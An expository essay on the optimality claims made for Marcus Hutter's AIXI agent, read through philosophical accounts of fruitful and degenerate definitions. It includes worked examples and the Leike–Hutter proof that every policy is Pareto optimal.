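# AIXI's optimality notions as fruitful but degenerate definitions

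## What AIXI is and why it was called optimal

AIXI is a mathematical model of an ideal learning agent. The computer scientist Marcus Hutter proposed it in 2000 to define the best possible behaviour for an agent that starts out knowing nothing about its world, a question that artificial intelligence research usually leaves informal. The model combines sequential decision theory with Ray Solomonoff's theory of prediction from the 1960s. Sequential decision theory prescribes how to act when the agent knows the probabilities that govern its surroundings. Solomonoff's theory handles unknown probabilities by considering every computable hypothesis at once and favouring the simple ones. No computer can run AIXI exactly, and Hutter offered it as a definition of the goal of AI research.

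Hutter later proved that AIXI is optimal in several exact senses. In 2015, Leike and Hutter published results in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that they judged to undermine "all existing optimality properties for AIXI". By then, these definitions had been yielding theorems for fifteen years, so the case is a useful test of the more general idea that the number of theorems a definition yields shows its worth.

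### Policies, environments and value

The setting is reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards. At each time step *t*, the agent takes an action and the environment returns a percept, which consists of an observation and a reward. In the summary of his book *Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2005), Hutter gives the examples of a limb movement for an action and a camera image for an observation. Rewards can be very scarce. A chess player might receive +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 at all other times. The history is the record of all actions and percepts so far.

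A policy is a rule that gives the agent's next action for every possible history. The theory doesn't model an agent's internal workings, so "agent" and "policy" mean the same thing. An environment is a rule that gives the probabilities of the next observation and reward, given the history and the agent's action. These probabilities may depend on the entire past. Most learning algorithms assume that the world has a manageable number of states to which the agent keeps returning. Hutter drops this assumption in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*, the April 2000 paper that introduced AIXI. He treats the complete history as the state, so no state ever occurs twice.

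To compare policies one needs a single number for how well each does. Leike and Hutter take rewards between 0 and 1 and finite sets of actions and percepts, and they fix a discount γ<sub>t</sub> ≥ 0 for each step, chosen so that the discounts add up to a finite total. Write Γ<sub>t</sub> for the sum of the discounts from step *t* onwards. Let *h* be the history before step *t*, let *a* = π(*h*) be the action that policy π takes there, and let *hae* be the history after the environment has replied with percept *e*, whose reward is *r*. The value of π in environment ν is then

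$$V_\nu^\pi(h) = \frac{1}{\Gamma_t}\sum_{e}\nu(e \mid h,a)\,\bigl[\gamma_t\, r + \Gamma_{t+1}V_\nu^\pi(hae)\bigr].$$

The bracket holds the reward of the present step plus the value of everything after it, each with its discount. The sum averages over the possible percepts, and dividing by Γ<sub>t</sub> keeps the result between 0 and 1. With discounts of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, an agent that receives reward 1 at every step has value 1, and one that receives it only at the first step has value 1/2. If the discounts are zero after some step *m*, the agent has a finite lifetime and later rewards do not matter to it. Hutter's early papers use this finite version and simply add up the rewards.

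When the environment is known, finding the highest-value policy is a planning problem, limited only by computing power. Hutter considered this part of his theory unremarkable. The difficulty arises when the agent does not know which environment it is in.

### The universal mixture

Solomonoff's remedy for ignorance is to keep every hypothesis and weight each by its simplicity, measured by program length. The programs run on a chosen reference machine, which is a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program. Choosing the machine is in effect choosing a programming language. The Kolmogorov complexity *K* of an object is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it on the reference machine. An environment ν receives the weight 2<sup>−*K*(ν)</sup>, so each extra bit of complexity halves the weight.

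AIXI assigns a weight to every lower semicomputable environment, meaning one whose probabilities a program can approximate from below, perhaps with no way to tell how close the approximation is. This class is slightly larger than the class of computable environments, which it contains. The probabilities of the next percept may also add up to less than 1, and the shortfall can be read as the chance that the environment ends. The larger class is used because a program can list all its members, whereas no program can list exactly the environments whose probabilities are fully computable.

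A universal prior is any assignment *w* of positive weights to all these environments with a total of at most 1. The weights 2<sup>−*K*(ν)</sup> are the standard choice, though the definition requires only that no weight be zero. Each universal prior gives rise to a universal mixture, written ξ, which is the weighted average of all the environments:

$$\xi(e_1 \ldots e_t \mid a_1 \ldots a_t) = \sum_{\nu} w_\nu\,\nu(e_1 \ldots e_t \mid a_1 \ldots a_t).$$

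Such a mixture can also be built from random programs. Here ξ is the probability that the reference machine prints the given percepts when its input is the agent's actions and a program made of random coin flips. Short programs are more likely to come up by chance than long ones, so this construction has the same preference for simplicity. The two constructions agree up to a constant factor.

AIXI is a policy with the highest possible value in a universal mixture. Such a policy always exists under the assumptions above, and it is unique except for ties, which the agent may break as it likes. Since there are many universal priors there are also many AIXIs, one for each. In the finite-lifetime version Hutter writes the whole definition in one line:

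$$a_k = \arg\max_{a_k}\sum_{o_k r_k}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{o_m r_m}\,(r_k+\cdots+r_m)\sum_{q}2^{-\ell(q)}.$$

The last sum runs over every program *q*, of length ℓ(*q*), that returns exactly the percepts *o*<sub>1</sub>*r*<sub>1</sub> … *o*<sub>m</sub>*r*<sub>m</sub> when the reference machine runs it on the actions *a*<sub>1</sub> … *a*<sub>m</sub>. Maximisation and averaging alternate because the agent can choose each action only after seeing the previous percept. The formula has no separate learning procedure. Programs that contradict the history drop out of the sum, and the remaining programs determine the next action.

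The theory assumes only that the world is computable. Hutter thinks modern physics supports this assumption, but the philosopher Tom Sterkenburg, in *Solomonoff Induction* (2026), considers it substantive and hard to evaluate.

### A choice between two environments

A small case shows how the weights settle what the agent does. It rests on a fact that Hutter, in *Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures* (2002), puts at the foundation of his proofs: the value of a policy in a mixture is the weighted average of its values in the component environments,

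$$V_\xi^\pi = \sum_\nu w_\nu V_\nu^\pi.$$

Suppose there are only two environments, A with weight 3/4 and B with weight 1/4, and two actions, left and right. The first action determines all later rewards. In A, going left brings reward 1 at every step and going right brings 0 at every step. In B the rewards are swapped. Going left has value 3/4 × 1 + 1/4 × 0 = 0.75 in the mixture and going right has value 0.25, so the agent goes left. Hutter used this pair of environments, which he called heaven and hell, in 2000 and again in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (2003), his long introduction to the theory.

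If the true environment is B, the agent receives reward 0 at the first step. Environment A gave that percept probability 0, so the weight of A drops to 0 and the weight of B rises to 1. The agent has now identified its environment but cannot use that knowledge. It would have gone right if the two initial weights had been swapped.

The agent weighs the rewards in both environments, so it does not always choose the best action for the likelier one. If going right in A brought reward 0.8 at every step instead of 0, going right would be worth 3/4 × 0.8 + 1/4 × 1 = 0.85. The agent would then go right, even though A has three times the weight of B and left is the best action in A. Left would become the better choice only if the weight of A exceeded 5/6.

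| First action | Value in A (weight 3/4) | Value in B (weight 1/4) | Value in the mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 1 | 0 | 0.75 |
| Right, original rewards | 0 | 1 | 0.25 |
| Right, with reward 0.8 in A | 0.8 | 1 | 0.85 |

AIXI does the same sum over infinitely many environments, with weights that come from the reference machine.

### Why the reference machine seemed harmless

A program's length depends on the programming language, so its weight does too. For a long time this seemed like a minor detail, for two reasons from the theory of prediction.

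The first is the invariance theorem for program length. For any two universal machines *U* and *U′* there is a constant *c* such that

$$|K_U(x) - K_{U'}(x)| \le c \quad\text{for every string } x.$$

The proof is that machine *U* can run an interpreter for the language of *U′*, so putting that interpreter before any program for *U′* gives a program for *U*. The same works in the other direction, so *c* need be no larger than the length of the longer interpreter. The constant may be large, but it does not depend on the string.

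The second reason is the error bound for Solomonoff prediction. The task is to predict a sequence of bits one at a time. Solomonoff's distribution *M* gives each finite string *x* the probability that the reference machine, fed with coin flips, prints something that begins with *x*. (Papers on prediction often call *M* the universal prior.) The predictor always bets on the bit to which *M* gives the higher probability, given the bits so far. Suppose a program of length *K* prints the true sequence. The coin flips spell out that program with probability 2<sup>−*K*</sup>, so *M* gives every beginning of the true sequence at least that much probability. Whenever the predictor errs, *M* had given the actual bit a probability of at most 1/2, given the bits before it, so the probability of the sequence so far falls by half or more. That probability can never fall below 2<sup>−*K*</sup>, so the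 predictor makes at most *K* errors, however long the sequence is.

Together the two results make the effect of choosing a different machine look small and bounded. If the shortest program for some infinite sequence has 1,000 bits on one machine, and a 500-bit interpreter lets a second machine run the first machine's programs, then the predictor built on the second machine makes at most 1,500 errors over the whole sequence.

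Sequences with an element of chance behave in much the same way. If a computable distribution μ generates the bits, the expected squared differences between *M*'s predictions and the true probabilities, added up over all time, come to at most ½ ln 2 · *K*(μ) plus a constant, as Solomonoff proved in 1978. A finite total means that the differences shrink to zero. Hutter extended the result to decisions based on the predictions. Let *L* be the loss expected over the first *n* steps from a predictor that knows μ, with the loss at each step between 0 and 1. The universal predictor then loses at most

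$$2\ln 2\cdot K(\mu) + 2\sqrt{L\cdot \ln 2\cdot K(\mu)}$$

more than that. Per step, the excess shrinks in proportion to 1/√*n*. Hutter concluded in 2003 that, computing time aside, "the problem of sequence prediction has been solved in a universal way".

Sterkenburg gives a version that makes the role of the prior clear. The loss at each step is the negative logarithm of the probability that the predictor gave to the bit that came next. On any sequence, a mixture's total loss is at most −log *w* more than that of a component of weight *w*. Changing the prior changes this bound by a fixed amount. Sterkenburg does not accept that Solomonoff has thereby found a universal method of prediction, because an argument that goes back to Hilary Putnam shows that no computable predictor can succeed on all computable sequences, and a method that nobody can carry out is doubtful. His objection leaves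 the bounds intact and does not depend on the choice of machine.

AIXI does not have the same tolerance for the choice of universal machine. In the example of heaven and hell, a threefold change in each weight was enough to reverse the decision, and Leike and Hutter proved that AIXI has no invariance theorem. Hutter's earlier results had made such tolerance natural to expect. He proved in 2000 that any two universal mixtures of the standard kind agree up to a constant factor, and that the mixture's predictions of the next percept converge to the true probabilities along the history that the agent's own actions produce. He also wrote that AIXI "(slightly) depends" on the choice of universal machine, and he required only "any reasonable *U*" in the summary of his 2005 book.

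### What Hutter claimed

According to the abstract of the April 2000 paper, there are strong arguments that AIXI is "the most intelligent unbiased agent possible", where unbiased means that the agent's design does not depend on the true environment. Hutter called a model universal if it is unbiased and "able to solve any solvable problem and learn any learnable task". A universal model is universally optimal if no program solves or learns significantly faster, measured in steps of interaction. The paper states its main claim as an expectation: "we expect AIξ to be universally optimal", where AIξ is its usual name for AIXI. That December, the abstract of *Towards a Universal Theory of Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Probability* (2000) claimed strong arguments that the model "behaves optimal in any computable environment".

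Hutter had hoped for bounds like those for prediction, with a shortfall in reward that depends only on the complexity of the environment, but he showed by two examples that no agent can achieve them. One was heaven and hell. In the other, only one of a very large number of actions earns a reward, and an agent can find it only by trying them one by one. He acknowledged that he could not have a proof without knowing what to prove.

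Hutter offered two substitutes in the same paper. The first was an ordering of policies by intelligence, in which one policy is at least as intelligent as another if its expected reward in the universal mixture is at least as high after every possible history. AIXI comes first in this ordering by definition, and Hutter said he firmly believed that the ordering captures what people mean by intelligence. The second was a claim that the proportion of steps at which AIXI acts differently from an agent that knows the true environment tends to zero for every environment "of relevance". He added this qualifier because he could not exclude strange exceptions.

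In 2002, Hutter proved that AIXI is Pareto optimal, meaning that no policy can match it in every environment and beat it in one. He also proved a stricter version, which he named balanced Pareto optimality. Both theorems hold for any class of environments and any positive weights. A third theorem concerns policies that Hutter calls self-optimising, whose average reward approaches the best attainable average in every environment of a class as the lifetime grows. If a class has such a policy, then the policy that is best for a mixture over that class is also self-optimising. Hutter described Pareto optimality as necessary for an agent that aims to be optimal, but did not present it as sufficient.

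In his 2003 introduction, Hutter also argued that AIXI can be regarded as "optimal by construction". Statisticians facing slot machines with unknown odds often assume a uniform prior over the odds, find the strategy with the highest expected winnings, and call it optimal without asking for a further theorem. AIXI likewise maximizes expected reward, but under a prior based on simplicity.

The summary of the 2005 book uses the second of the two claims of 2000 to explain the first. It says that no unbiased agent can be more intelligent than AIXI, in that AIXI "behaves optimally in any computable environment". As before, Hutter writes that there are strong arguments for this, but further down the same page he promises to explain and prove why AIXI is "the most intelligent general-purpose agent". He also offers a prize of 100 to 500 euros there for bounds on AIXI's value after a finite time, or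 for related optimality properties, and lists this problem among the core open questions. His retrospective *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012) describes AIXI as apparently "the first sound and complete theory of a universal optimal rational agent". Such language continued after the results of 2015, in which Leike and Hutter themselves allowed that AIXI may still serve as a gold standard for AI. The publisher's description of the textbook by Hutter, Quarel and Catt, *An Introduction to Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2024), calls AIXI "the theoretical gold standard for intelligent behavior".

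The word "optimal" thus covers several criteria:

- Pareto optimality: no other policy does at least as well in every environment of a class and better in at least one.
- Balanced Pareto optimality: no other policy has a higher average value over all environments, with the weights of a given universal prior.
- Maximal Legg-Hutter intelligence: the policy has the top score on a measure of intelligence that Shane Legg and Hutter built from that same average.
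- Optimality by construction: the policy maximises expected reward under a prior that one accepts as reasonable beforehand.
- Asymptotic optimality: the policy's value approaches the best attainable value as time passes, in every environment of a class.

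## What makes a mathematical definition fruitful or degenerate

Each of these criteria replaces the vague idea of the best possible agent with an exact definition. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap called such a replacement explication, and he gave his fullest account of it in *Logical Foundations of Probability* (1950). One of his examples is the everyday word "fish", which used to cover whales. Zoologists replaced it with a narrower concept that excludes whales, because that concept was more useful for research.

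Carnap asked four things of the new concept:

- Similarity: people can use it in most cases where they used the old one, though it may differ considerably.
- Exactness: it has explicit rules of use and a place in a system of other scientific concepts.
- Fruitfulness: it is "useful for the formulation of many universal statements".
- Simplicity: it is no more complicated than the other three requirements make necessary.

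The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Rudolf Carnap* stresses that all four are matters of degree. It adds that, for Carnap, a vague concept has no single correct replacement, and several may coexist for different purposes.

Carnap's universal statements are empirical laws for an empirical concept and theorems for a logical one. Temperature is fruitful because it occurs in many important laws, such as the law relating the pressure, volume and temperature of a gas. Frege's and Russell's definitions of the numbers allow one to prove the axioms of arithmetic as theorems of logic. Carnap's account of fruitfulness comes closer than any other to counting theorems. But a literal count would be useless, because any theorem has infinitely many consequences and nearly all of them are trivial. Later philosophers have therefore tried to say what the statements should be good for.

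### Questions, knowledge and goals

Philip Kitcher objected that Carnap's account fits biology and the earth sciences badly, because universal laws matter less there than in classical physics. Kitcher considers a scientific concept fruitful if it helps to answer significant questions, which can be significant for practical reasons or simply because people are curious about the answer. His examples for the concept of a gene include how to find the genes in a fully sequenced genome and whether one can speak of a "gene for" some trait without slipping into genetic determinism. A new definition of "gene" could help answer both questions without appearing in any law.

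Catarina Dutilh Novaes and Erich Reck look instead for new knowledge about the phenomena to which the old concept applied. They argue that a new concept that matched the old one perfectly could not reveal anything the old one had missed. The new concept therefore has to differ somewhat from the old one, which puts Carnap's demand for fruitfulness in tension with his demand for similarity.

Mark Pinder agrees with the general approach of these proposals but sees a weakness in each. Kitcher relies on the aims of science, and it is not obvious that science has aims beyond those of the people who do it. Dutilh Novaes and Reck do not explain how to work out what counts as success in a particular field. On Pinder's account, a new concept is fruitful insofar as adopting it would bring progress towards the relevant theoretical goals. A goal is theoretical if reaching it would in itself improve a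 theory in a way that scientists value, such as by increasing its scope, explanatory power or coherence with other theories. The relevant goals are those that the person or institution has in mind when replacing the concept.

Pinder applies this to the word "planet". For most of the twentieth century it had no agreed definition, only nine accepted instances and some clear non-instances, such as the Moon. Then astronomers discovered Eris, a distant body much like Pluto. In 2006 the International Astronomical Union (IAU) considered two definitions. Under the draft definition, a planet orbits the Sun and is large enough for its own gravity to have made it round. The definition the IAU adopted also requires a planet to have cleared its neighbourhood of debris. Pluto and Eris are planets only under the draft.

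Either definition would have given the IAU the clearly defined terms it wanted, but the IAU also wanted a classification that reflected current understanding of the solar system, and the two definitions differ in how well they provide one. The ratio of a body's mass to the combined mass of everything else in its neighbourhood is above 5,000 for each of the bodies from Mercury to Neptune, but only 0.33 for the largest asteroid, 0.1 for Eris and 0.07 for Pluto. This gap reflects how the solar system formed. At some distances from the Sun, a single body came to dominate and swept up or scattered the material around it, while elsewhere the bodies stopped at an earlier stage. The extra condition captures that difference, so Pinder concludes that the IAU chose the more fruitful concept.

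This verdict requires judgement rather than a count of laws. Pinder admits that two theorists with the same goals may judge a case differently without either being mistaken. His account also gives people much control over the standard for their own definitions, since they choose the goals. He replies that a goal must still promise to improve some theory, and that critics can attack the goal itself. For example, someone who wants to reduce all of science to statements about sense-data may find concepts that are fruitful for that purpose, but many philosophers would still call the project a dead end.

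### Natural definitions

Mathematicians often praise a definition as natural. San Mauro and Venturi, in *Naturalness in Mathematics* (2015), found that the word has become much more common in reviews of mathematical work over recent decades. They argue that its meaning shifts as mathematics develops, and that calling something natural is partly a way of recommending it. Coumans and Consoli, in *Definitions in practice* (2023), list three senses of the word that the philosopher David Corfield distinguished. A natural concept may be one that turns up in parts of mathematics where many people work, one that somebody was bound to discover, or one whose definition does not depend on choices.

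In *Mathematical Concepts and Definitions* (2008), Jamie Tappenden argues that "natural" means more than "convenient". His example is the Legendre symbol, a definition from arithmetic with remainders that looks artificial. When the squares of 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6 are divided by 7, the remainders are 1, 4, 2, 2, 4 and 1. So 1, 2 and 4 are squares modulo 7, while 3, 5 and 6 are not. A famous theorem called quadratic reciprocity connects such facts for any two different odd primes *p* and *q*. It states that *p* is a square modulo *q* exactly when *q* is a square modulo *p*, unless both primes leave remainder 3 when divided by 4, in which case exactly one is a square modulo the other. For example, 3 and 7 both leave remainder 3 when divided by 4. 7 is a square modulo 3, because it leaves remainder 1 and 1 is a square, but 3 is not a square modulo 7.

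The Legendre symbol is defined by cases:

$$\left(\frac{n}{p}\right)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } n \text{ is a square modulo } p \text{ and } p \text{ does not divide } n,\\ -1 & \text{if } n \text{ is not a square modulo } p,\\ 0 & \text{if } p \text{ divides } n.\end{cases}$$

With its help the theorem fits on one line:

$$\left(\frac{p}{q}\right)\left(\frac{q}{p}\right)=(-1)^{(p-1)(q-1)/4}.$$

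For 3 and 7 the exponent is 3, so the product is −1 and the two symbols differ.

Anyone can shorten a statement by hiding its cases inside a new symbol. Tappenden's example of a worthless unification is a joint theory of milkshakes and Saturn, built on the concept "is a milkshake or Saturn". The Legendre symbol also combines cases, but mathematicians can study it as a function for its own sake. One of its useful properties is that the symbol of a product is the product of the symbols. Modulo 7, for example, both 3 and 5 have the symbol −1, and their product 15 leaves remainder 1, whose symbol is 1. Dirichlet used a slightly generalised symbol to reduce the eight cases of Gauss's first proof of quadratic reciprocity to two.

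The best evidence came later, when mathematicians looked for similar laws for cubes and higher powers. After nearly two centuries of work they arrived at the Artin reciprocity law, which has quadratic reciprocity as a special case. The central function in that law, the Artin symbol, is much more general than the Legendre symbol but equals it in the quadratic case. Tappenden concludes that the Legendre symbol is natural and that the reasons are mathematical. Nobody could have known it was natural just by looking at the form of the definition. Coumans and Consoli also report a more qualified judgement by Audrey Yap, who finds the symbol highly fruitful for proving reciprocity but thinks the basic relation of leaving equal remainders is more widely applicable.

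Later work can even change which definition of a familiar word counts as the proper one. Schools define a prime as a number other than 1 that is divisible only by 1 and itself. For whole numbers, this is equivalent to requiring that whenever the number divides a product, it divides one of the factors. The two conditions are not equivalent among numbers of the form *a* + *b*√−5, where *a* and *b* are whole. There, 2 divides 6, which equals (1 + √−5)(1 − √−5), but 2 divides neither of those factors, even though it cannot be factored further itself. Algebraic number theorists reserve the word "prime" for numbers that meet the condition about products, because the most significant facts about primes depend on it.

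### Definitions that come out of proofs

In *Proofs and Refutations (I)* (1963), Imre Lakatos examines how such definitions arise. He argues that informal mathematics grows when people make guesses and improve them through criticism, rather than by a steady increase in the number of established theorems. He illustrates this with a dialogue in an imaginary classroom about a law that Leonhard Euler noticed in 1750. If a polyhedron, a solid with flat faces, has *V* corners, *E* edges and *F* faces, then *V* − *E* + *F* = 2. For a cube, 8 − 12 + 6 = 2.

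The teacher offers a proof in three steps. First, he treats the polyhedron as hollow and made of thin rubber, cuts out one face, and stretches the rest flat on the blackboard. With one face gone, the total should be 1. Second, he draws diagonals until every face is a triangle. Each diagonal adds one edge and one face, so the total stays the same. Third, he removes the triangles one by one. Each removal takes away either a face and an edge, or a face, two edges and a corner, so the total still doesn't change. The last triangle has three corners, three edges and one face, which gives 3 − 3 + 1 = 1.

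The counterexamples in *Proofs and Refutations* include a cube with a cube-shaped hollow inside and two tetrahedra (pyramids with four triangular faces) joined along an edge. The table lists two more from the dialogue.

| Solid | *V* | *E* | *F* | *V* − *E* + *F* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cube | 8 | 12 | 6 | 2 |
| Cube with a cube-shaped hollow inside | 16 | 24 | 12 | 4 |
| Two tetrahedra joined along an edge | 6 | 11 | 8 | 3 |
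| Square picture frame | 16 | 32 | 16 | 0 |
| Cube with a smaller cube in the middle of its top face | 16 | 24 | 11 | 3 |

One pupil defends the law by monster-barring, which means redefining a term to exclude a counterexample. The pupil insists that a polyhedron is a surface, not a solid, so the hollow cube is two polyhedra. When the joined tetrahedra come up, the pupil adds that exactly two faces must meet at each edge. The picture frame meets both conditions but still breaks the law. Charlotte Werndl (2009) explains in *Justifying Definitions in Mathematics* that this method is flawed because it ignores the proof, so after each redefinition nobody knows whether the law is true.

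The better method is to find the step of the proof that fails. The hollow cube, the joined tetrahedra and the picture frame all fail at the first step, because the rubber will not lie flat after one face is removed. The cube with a smaller cube on top fails at the second. The larger cube's top face is a ring, and a line from its outer border to its inner one adds an edge without dividing the face. Each failure exposes a hidden assumption, which becomes a condition in an improved theorem. That theorem covers polyhedra that will lie flat after losing a face and in which a diagonal always divides a face in two. Lakatos calls concepts that arise in this way proof-generated. He also recommends looking for them in the proofs of other theorems. In a passage quoted in the blog post *Lakatos as Dialectical Realist* (2009), he writes that such a concept may lie "at the crossroads of different proofs"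 and so turn out to be of basic importance.

Monster-barring has some merit. Lakatos reconsiders it later in the dialogue, where a pupil suggests that it was the people with the counterexamples who stretched the word "polyhedron". An exclusion that looks like an excuse may also turn out to have a good reason. The usual reason for not counting 1 as a prime is that numbers would otherwise have more than one factorisation into primes. But Tappenden quotes a number theorist who gives a deeper reason. In a wide range of number systems, modern algebra distinguishes primes from units, the numbers that divide 1, and 1 is a unit.

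Werndl accepts proof-generated definitions as long as the theorem they were introduced to prove is valuable. Her example is uniform convergence. Mathematicians once conjectured that if a sequence of continuous functions converges, its limit is continuous too. The functions *x*, *x*², *x*³ and so on, taken between 0 and 1, refute this if they only have to converge at each point separately, because their limit is 0 everywhere except at 1, where it is 1. The conjecture becomes a theorem if convergence must be uniform, meaning that the largest gap between the functions and their limit shrinks to zero.

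But she argues that Lakatos described only one of several good ways to justify a definition. She studied the main definitions of randomness in ergodic theory, the mathematics of how systems behave in the long run, and found only one that was proof-generated. Some of the others express an informal idea that helps people understand the natural world. Some are equivalent, in a natural way, to a condition that mathematicians already cared about. Others simplify an accepted definition by dropping a redundant part. A definition can have more than one of these justifications.

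The distinction matters because people sometimes credit a definition with the wrong justification. Werndl found that some philosophers thought one definition of a random system expressed an intuitive idea of randomness, when its real merit was its equivalence to another definition. She also holds that neat connections to other concepts count in a definition's favour but cannot justify it on their own, since one could still ask why it was worth studying.

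### Three kinds of degeneracy

A definition can be fruitful on several of these accounts and still fail to distinguish the things it was meant to distinguish. Dutilh Novaes and Reck observe that a new concept may cover too much or too little compared with the old one. The usual first-order axioms of arithmetic, for instance, hold for the natural numbers but also for many nonstandard structures. A degenerate definition fails completely, because everything qualifies, nothing qualifies, or an arbitrary choice decides what qualifies. Such a definition fails Carnap's similarity criterion but can still yield theorems.

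A definition's usefulness also depends on its purpose. Under the usual axioms of set theory, every set can be well-ordered, meaning that one can arrange its members so that every non-empty subset has a first member. This property is useless for telling sets apart, but mathematicians value the theorem because it holds for every set.

Carl Hempel showed that three plausible-sounding principles about when evidence confirms a hypothesis together imply that every statement confirms every other, so that everything qualifies as evidence for everything. The first principle is that a statement confirms itself. The second is that evidence for a claim also confirms any stronger theory that implies the claim, as observations that support Kepler's laws of planetary motion support Newton's theory of gravity. The third is that evidence for a theory confirms whatever follows from the theory. For any two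 statements *A* and *B*, *A* confirms *A* by the first principle, so it confirms the stronger statement "*A* and *B*" by the second, and therefore it confirms *B* by the third.

Carnap traced the trouble to two meanings of "confirm", as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains. Evidence may make a hypothesis likely, or only likelier than before. If *A* is "the coin landed heads" and *B* is "the die shows six", learning *A* raises the probability of "*A* and *B*" from 1/12 to 1/6, so *A* confirms "*A* and *B*" in the sense of making it likelier. But the probability of *B* stays at 1/6, so the last step of the argument fails. If confirming means making likely, the last step is sound but the one before it fails, since a probability of 1/6 doesn't make "*A* and *B*" likely. Either meaning gives a definition that separates the statements *A* confirms from those it doesn't.

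A definition can also fail because nothing satisfies it. For example, one definition of randomness calls an infinite sequence of coin tosses random if it has every property that such sequences have with probability 1, such as heads making up half of the tosses in the long run. But for any particular sequence *s*, being different from *s* is also a property that sequences have with probability 1, and *s* lacks it, so no sequence is random. In 1966 Per Martin-Löf solved the problem by requiring only those properties that an algorithm can test in a precise sense. There are few enough of these that a sequence of coin tosses has them all with probability 1.

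Werndl's own material includes a case in which an arbitrary choice would decide which of two systems counts as more random. The entropy of a system measures how much information its behaviour produces per step, but the amount depends on what the observer records. If a fair four-sided die is rolled forever, an observer who records each result exactly gets 2 bits per roll, and one who records only whether the die shows a 1 gets about 0.81 bits. A fair coin produces 1 bit per toss, so the die is more random than the coin for the first observer and less random for the second.

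In 1959 Yakov Sinai removed the choice by taking the highest value over all ways of dividing the possible states into finitely many groups. This gives 2 for the die and 1 for the coin. The quantity, now called Kolmogorov-Sinai entropy, is the one proof-generated definition in Werndl's study. It helped settle whether certain systems that look alike from one mathematical viewpoint can differ in structure. Werndl quotes Patrick Billingsley's remark, in a textbook, that entropy relative to some "naturally" selected division would have been useless for this problem.

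### Claims that are true by construction

A different complaint is that a claim is true by construction, meaning that it follows immediately from the definition of a term. This complaint is about what the claim can show, and the definition may still be good.

The centre of a list of numbers can be defined as the number that minimises the sum of squared distances to the members of the list. For the list 1, 2, 6 the centre is 3, and the sum is 4 + 1 + 9 = 14. No number has a smaller sum than the centre, but this is true by construction and gives no reason to care about centres. The same goes for AIXI's first place in Hutter's ordering of policies by intelligence. Yet the definition of a centre is not degenerate, because every list has exactly one centre. It also leads to a theorem that is not true by construction, namely that the centre is always the ordinary average.

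Having easy theorems can even count in favour of a definition. Tappenden quotes a textbook by Michael Spivak, which says that Stokes' theorem, a central result of calculus, is trivial "because the terms appearing in it have been properly defined" and that it has significant consequences. But the definition of the centre does not show that the centre is the best single number to represent a list, unless there is a reason for squaring the distances. If one adds up the plain distances instead, the best number for 1, 2, 6 is 2.

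## Pareto optimality, a criterion every agent meets

The name Pareto optimality comes from economics, where a distribution of goods is Pareto optimal if no change would make one person better off without making another worse off. Hutter applied the idea to policies, with environments in place of people, and proved in 2002 that AIXI is Pareto optimal. In 2015 he and Leike proved that every other policy is also Pareto optimal.

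### The definition and Hutter's proof

Let $\mathcal M$ be a class of environments. One policy dominates another in $\mathcal M$ if its value at the start is at least as high in every environment of $\mathcal M$ and higher in at least one. A policy π is Pareto optimal in $\mathcal M$ if no policy dominates it, which means that there is no policy π̃ with

$$V_\nu^{\tilde\pi}\ge V_\nu^{\pi}\ \text{ for all }\nu\in\mathcal M\quad\text{and}\quad V_\rho^{\tilde\pi}>V_\rho^{\pi}\ \text{ for some }\rho\in\mathcal M.$$

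Hutter arrived at this criterion because AIXI cannot have the highest value in every environment. A policy designed for the true environment will do better there and probably worse elsewhere. Since the agent does not know the true environment in advance, one can at least require that no other policy do better than the agent in some environment without doing worse in another.

The heaven and hell example, with two more actions, illustrates the criterion. As before, the class contains only environments A and B, and the first action determines all later rewards.

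| First action | Value in A | Value in B |
|---|---|---|
| Left | 1 | 0 |
| Right | 0 | 1 |
| Middle | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Back | 0.3 | 0.2 |

Middle dominates back, so an agent that goes back is not Pareto optimal. No single action dominates left, right or middle. But if agents may act randomly, choosing left or right with equal probability has value 0.5 in both environments and dominates middle.

Hutter's proof that AIXI is Pareto optimal takes one line. Suppose some policy π dominated AIXI. Since values in a mixture are weighted averages,

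$$V_\xi^{\pi}=\sum_{\nu}w_\nu V_\nu^{\pi}\;>\;\sum_{\nu}w_\nu V_\nu^{\text{AIXI}}=V_\xi^{\text{AIXI}}.$$

The inequality holds because each term on the left is at least as large as its counterpart on the right, and one is larger. But AIXI by definition has the highest possible value in ξ, so no such π exists.

The proof requires only that all the weights be positive, and it fails if any of them is zero. Suppose the table had a fifth action with value 1 in A and 0.5 in B, which would dominate left. An agent that gave B weight 0 would value the two actions equally and might go left. With any positive weight on B, it would value the fifth action more than left.

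The theorem does not depend on the size of the weights or on program length. A prior that favoured complicated environments over simple ones would also yield a Pareto optimal agent, as would a prior based on any other reference machine. So even in 2002 the theorem gave no reason to prefer AIXI to an agent that maximises expected reward under some other prior with positive weights. Hutter also proved a version for discounted rewards, in which no policy dominates AIXI from any point in any history onwards.

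It left open whether agents of an entirely different kind might also be Pareto optimal. The example of going middle suggests that they might. Whatever weights the two environments have, one of them has at least 1/2, so left or right has a value of at least 0.5 in the mixture, while middle has only 0.4. An agent that goes middle is therefore not the best for any choice of weights, but it is Pareto optimal among deterministic agents.

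### The proof that every policy qualifies

Leike and Hutter proved that every policy is Pareto optimal in any class that contains all the environments AIXI considers. Their proof is also by contradiction. They start with an arbitrary policy, the original, and suppose that a rival dominates it.

The rival does better in at least one environment, so at some point the two policies must choose different actions while there are still rewards to gain. Take the first history at which this happens, and let *k* be the next step. Until then, both policies have taken the same actions and received the same percepts.

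Now build an environment μ around that history. For the first *k* − 1 steps it returns exactly the percepts in the history, whatever the agent does. At step *k* it checks the agent's action. If the action is the one the original policy takes, the reward is 1 at that step and forever after. If it is anything else, the reward is 0 forever. The two policies earn the same rewards before step *k*. From then on the original earns everything and the rival nothing, so

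$$V_\mu^{\text{original}}-V_\mu^{\text{rival}}=\frac{\Gamma_k}{\Gamma_1}>0,$$

where Γ<sub>k</sub> is the sum of the discounts from step *k* onwards. The rival does worse than the original in μ, so it does not dominate the original after all.

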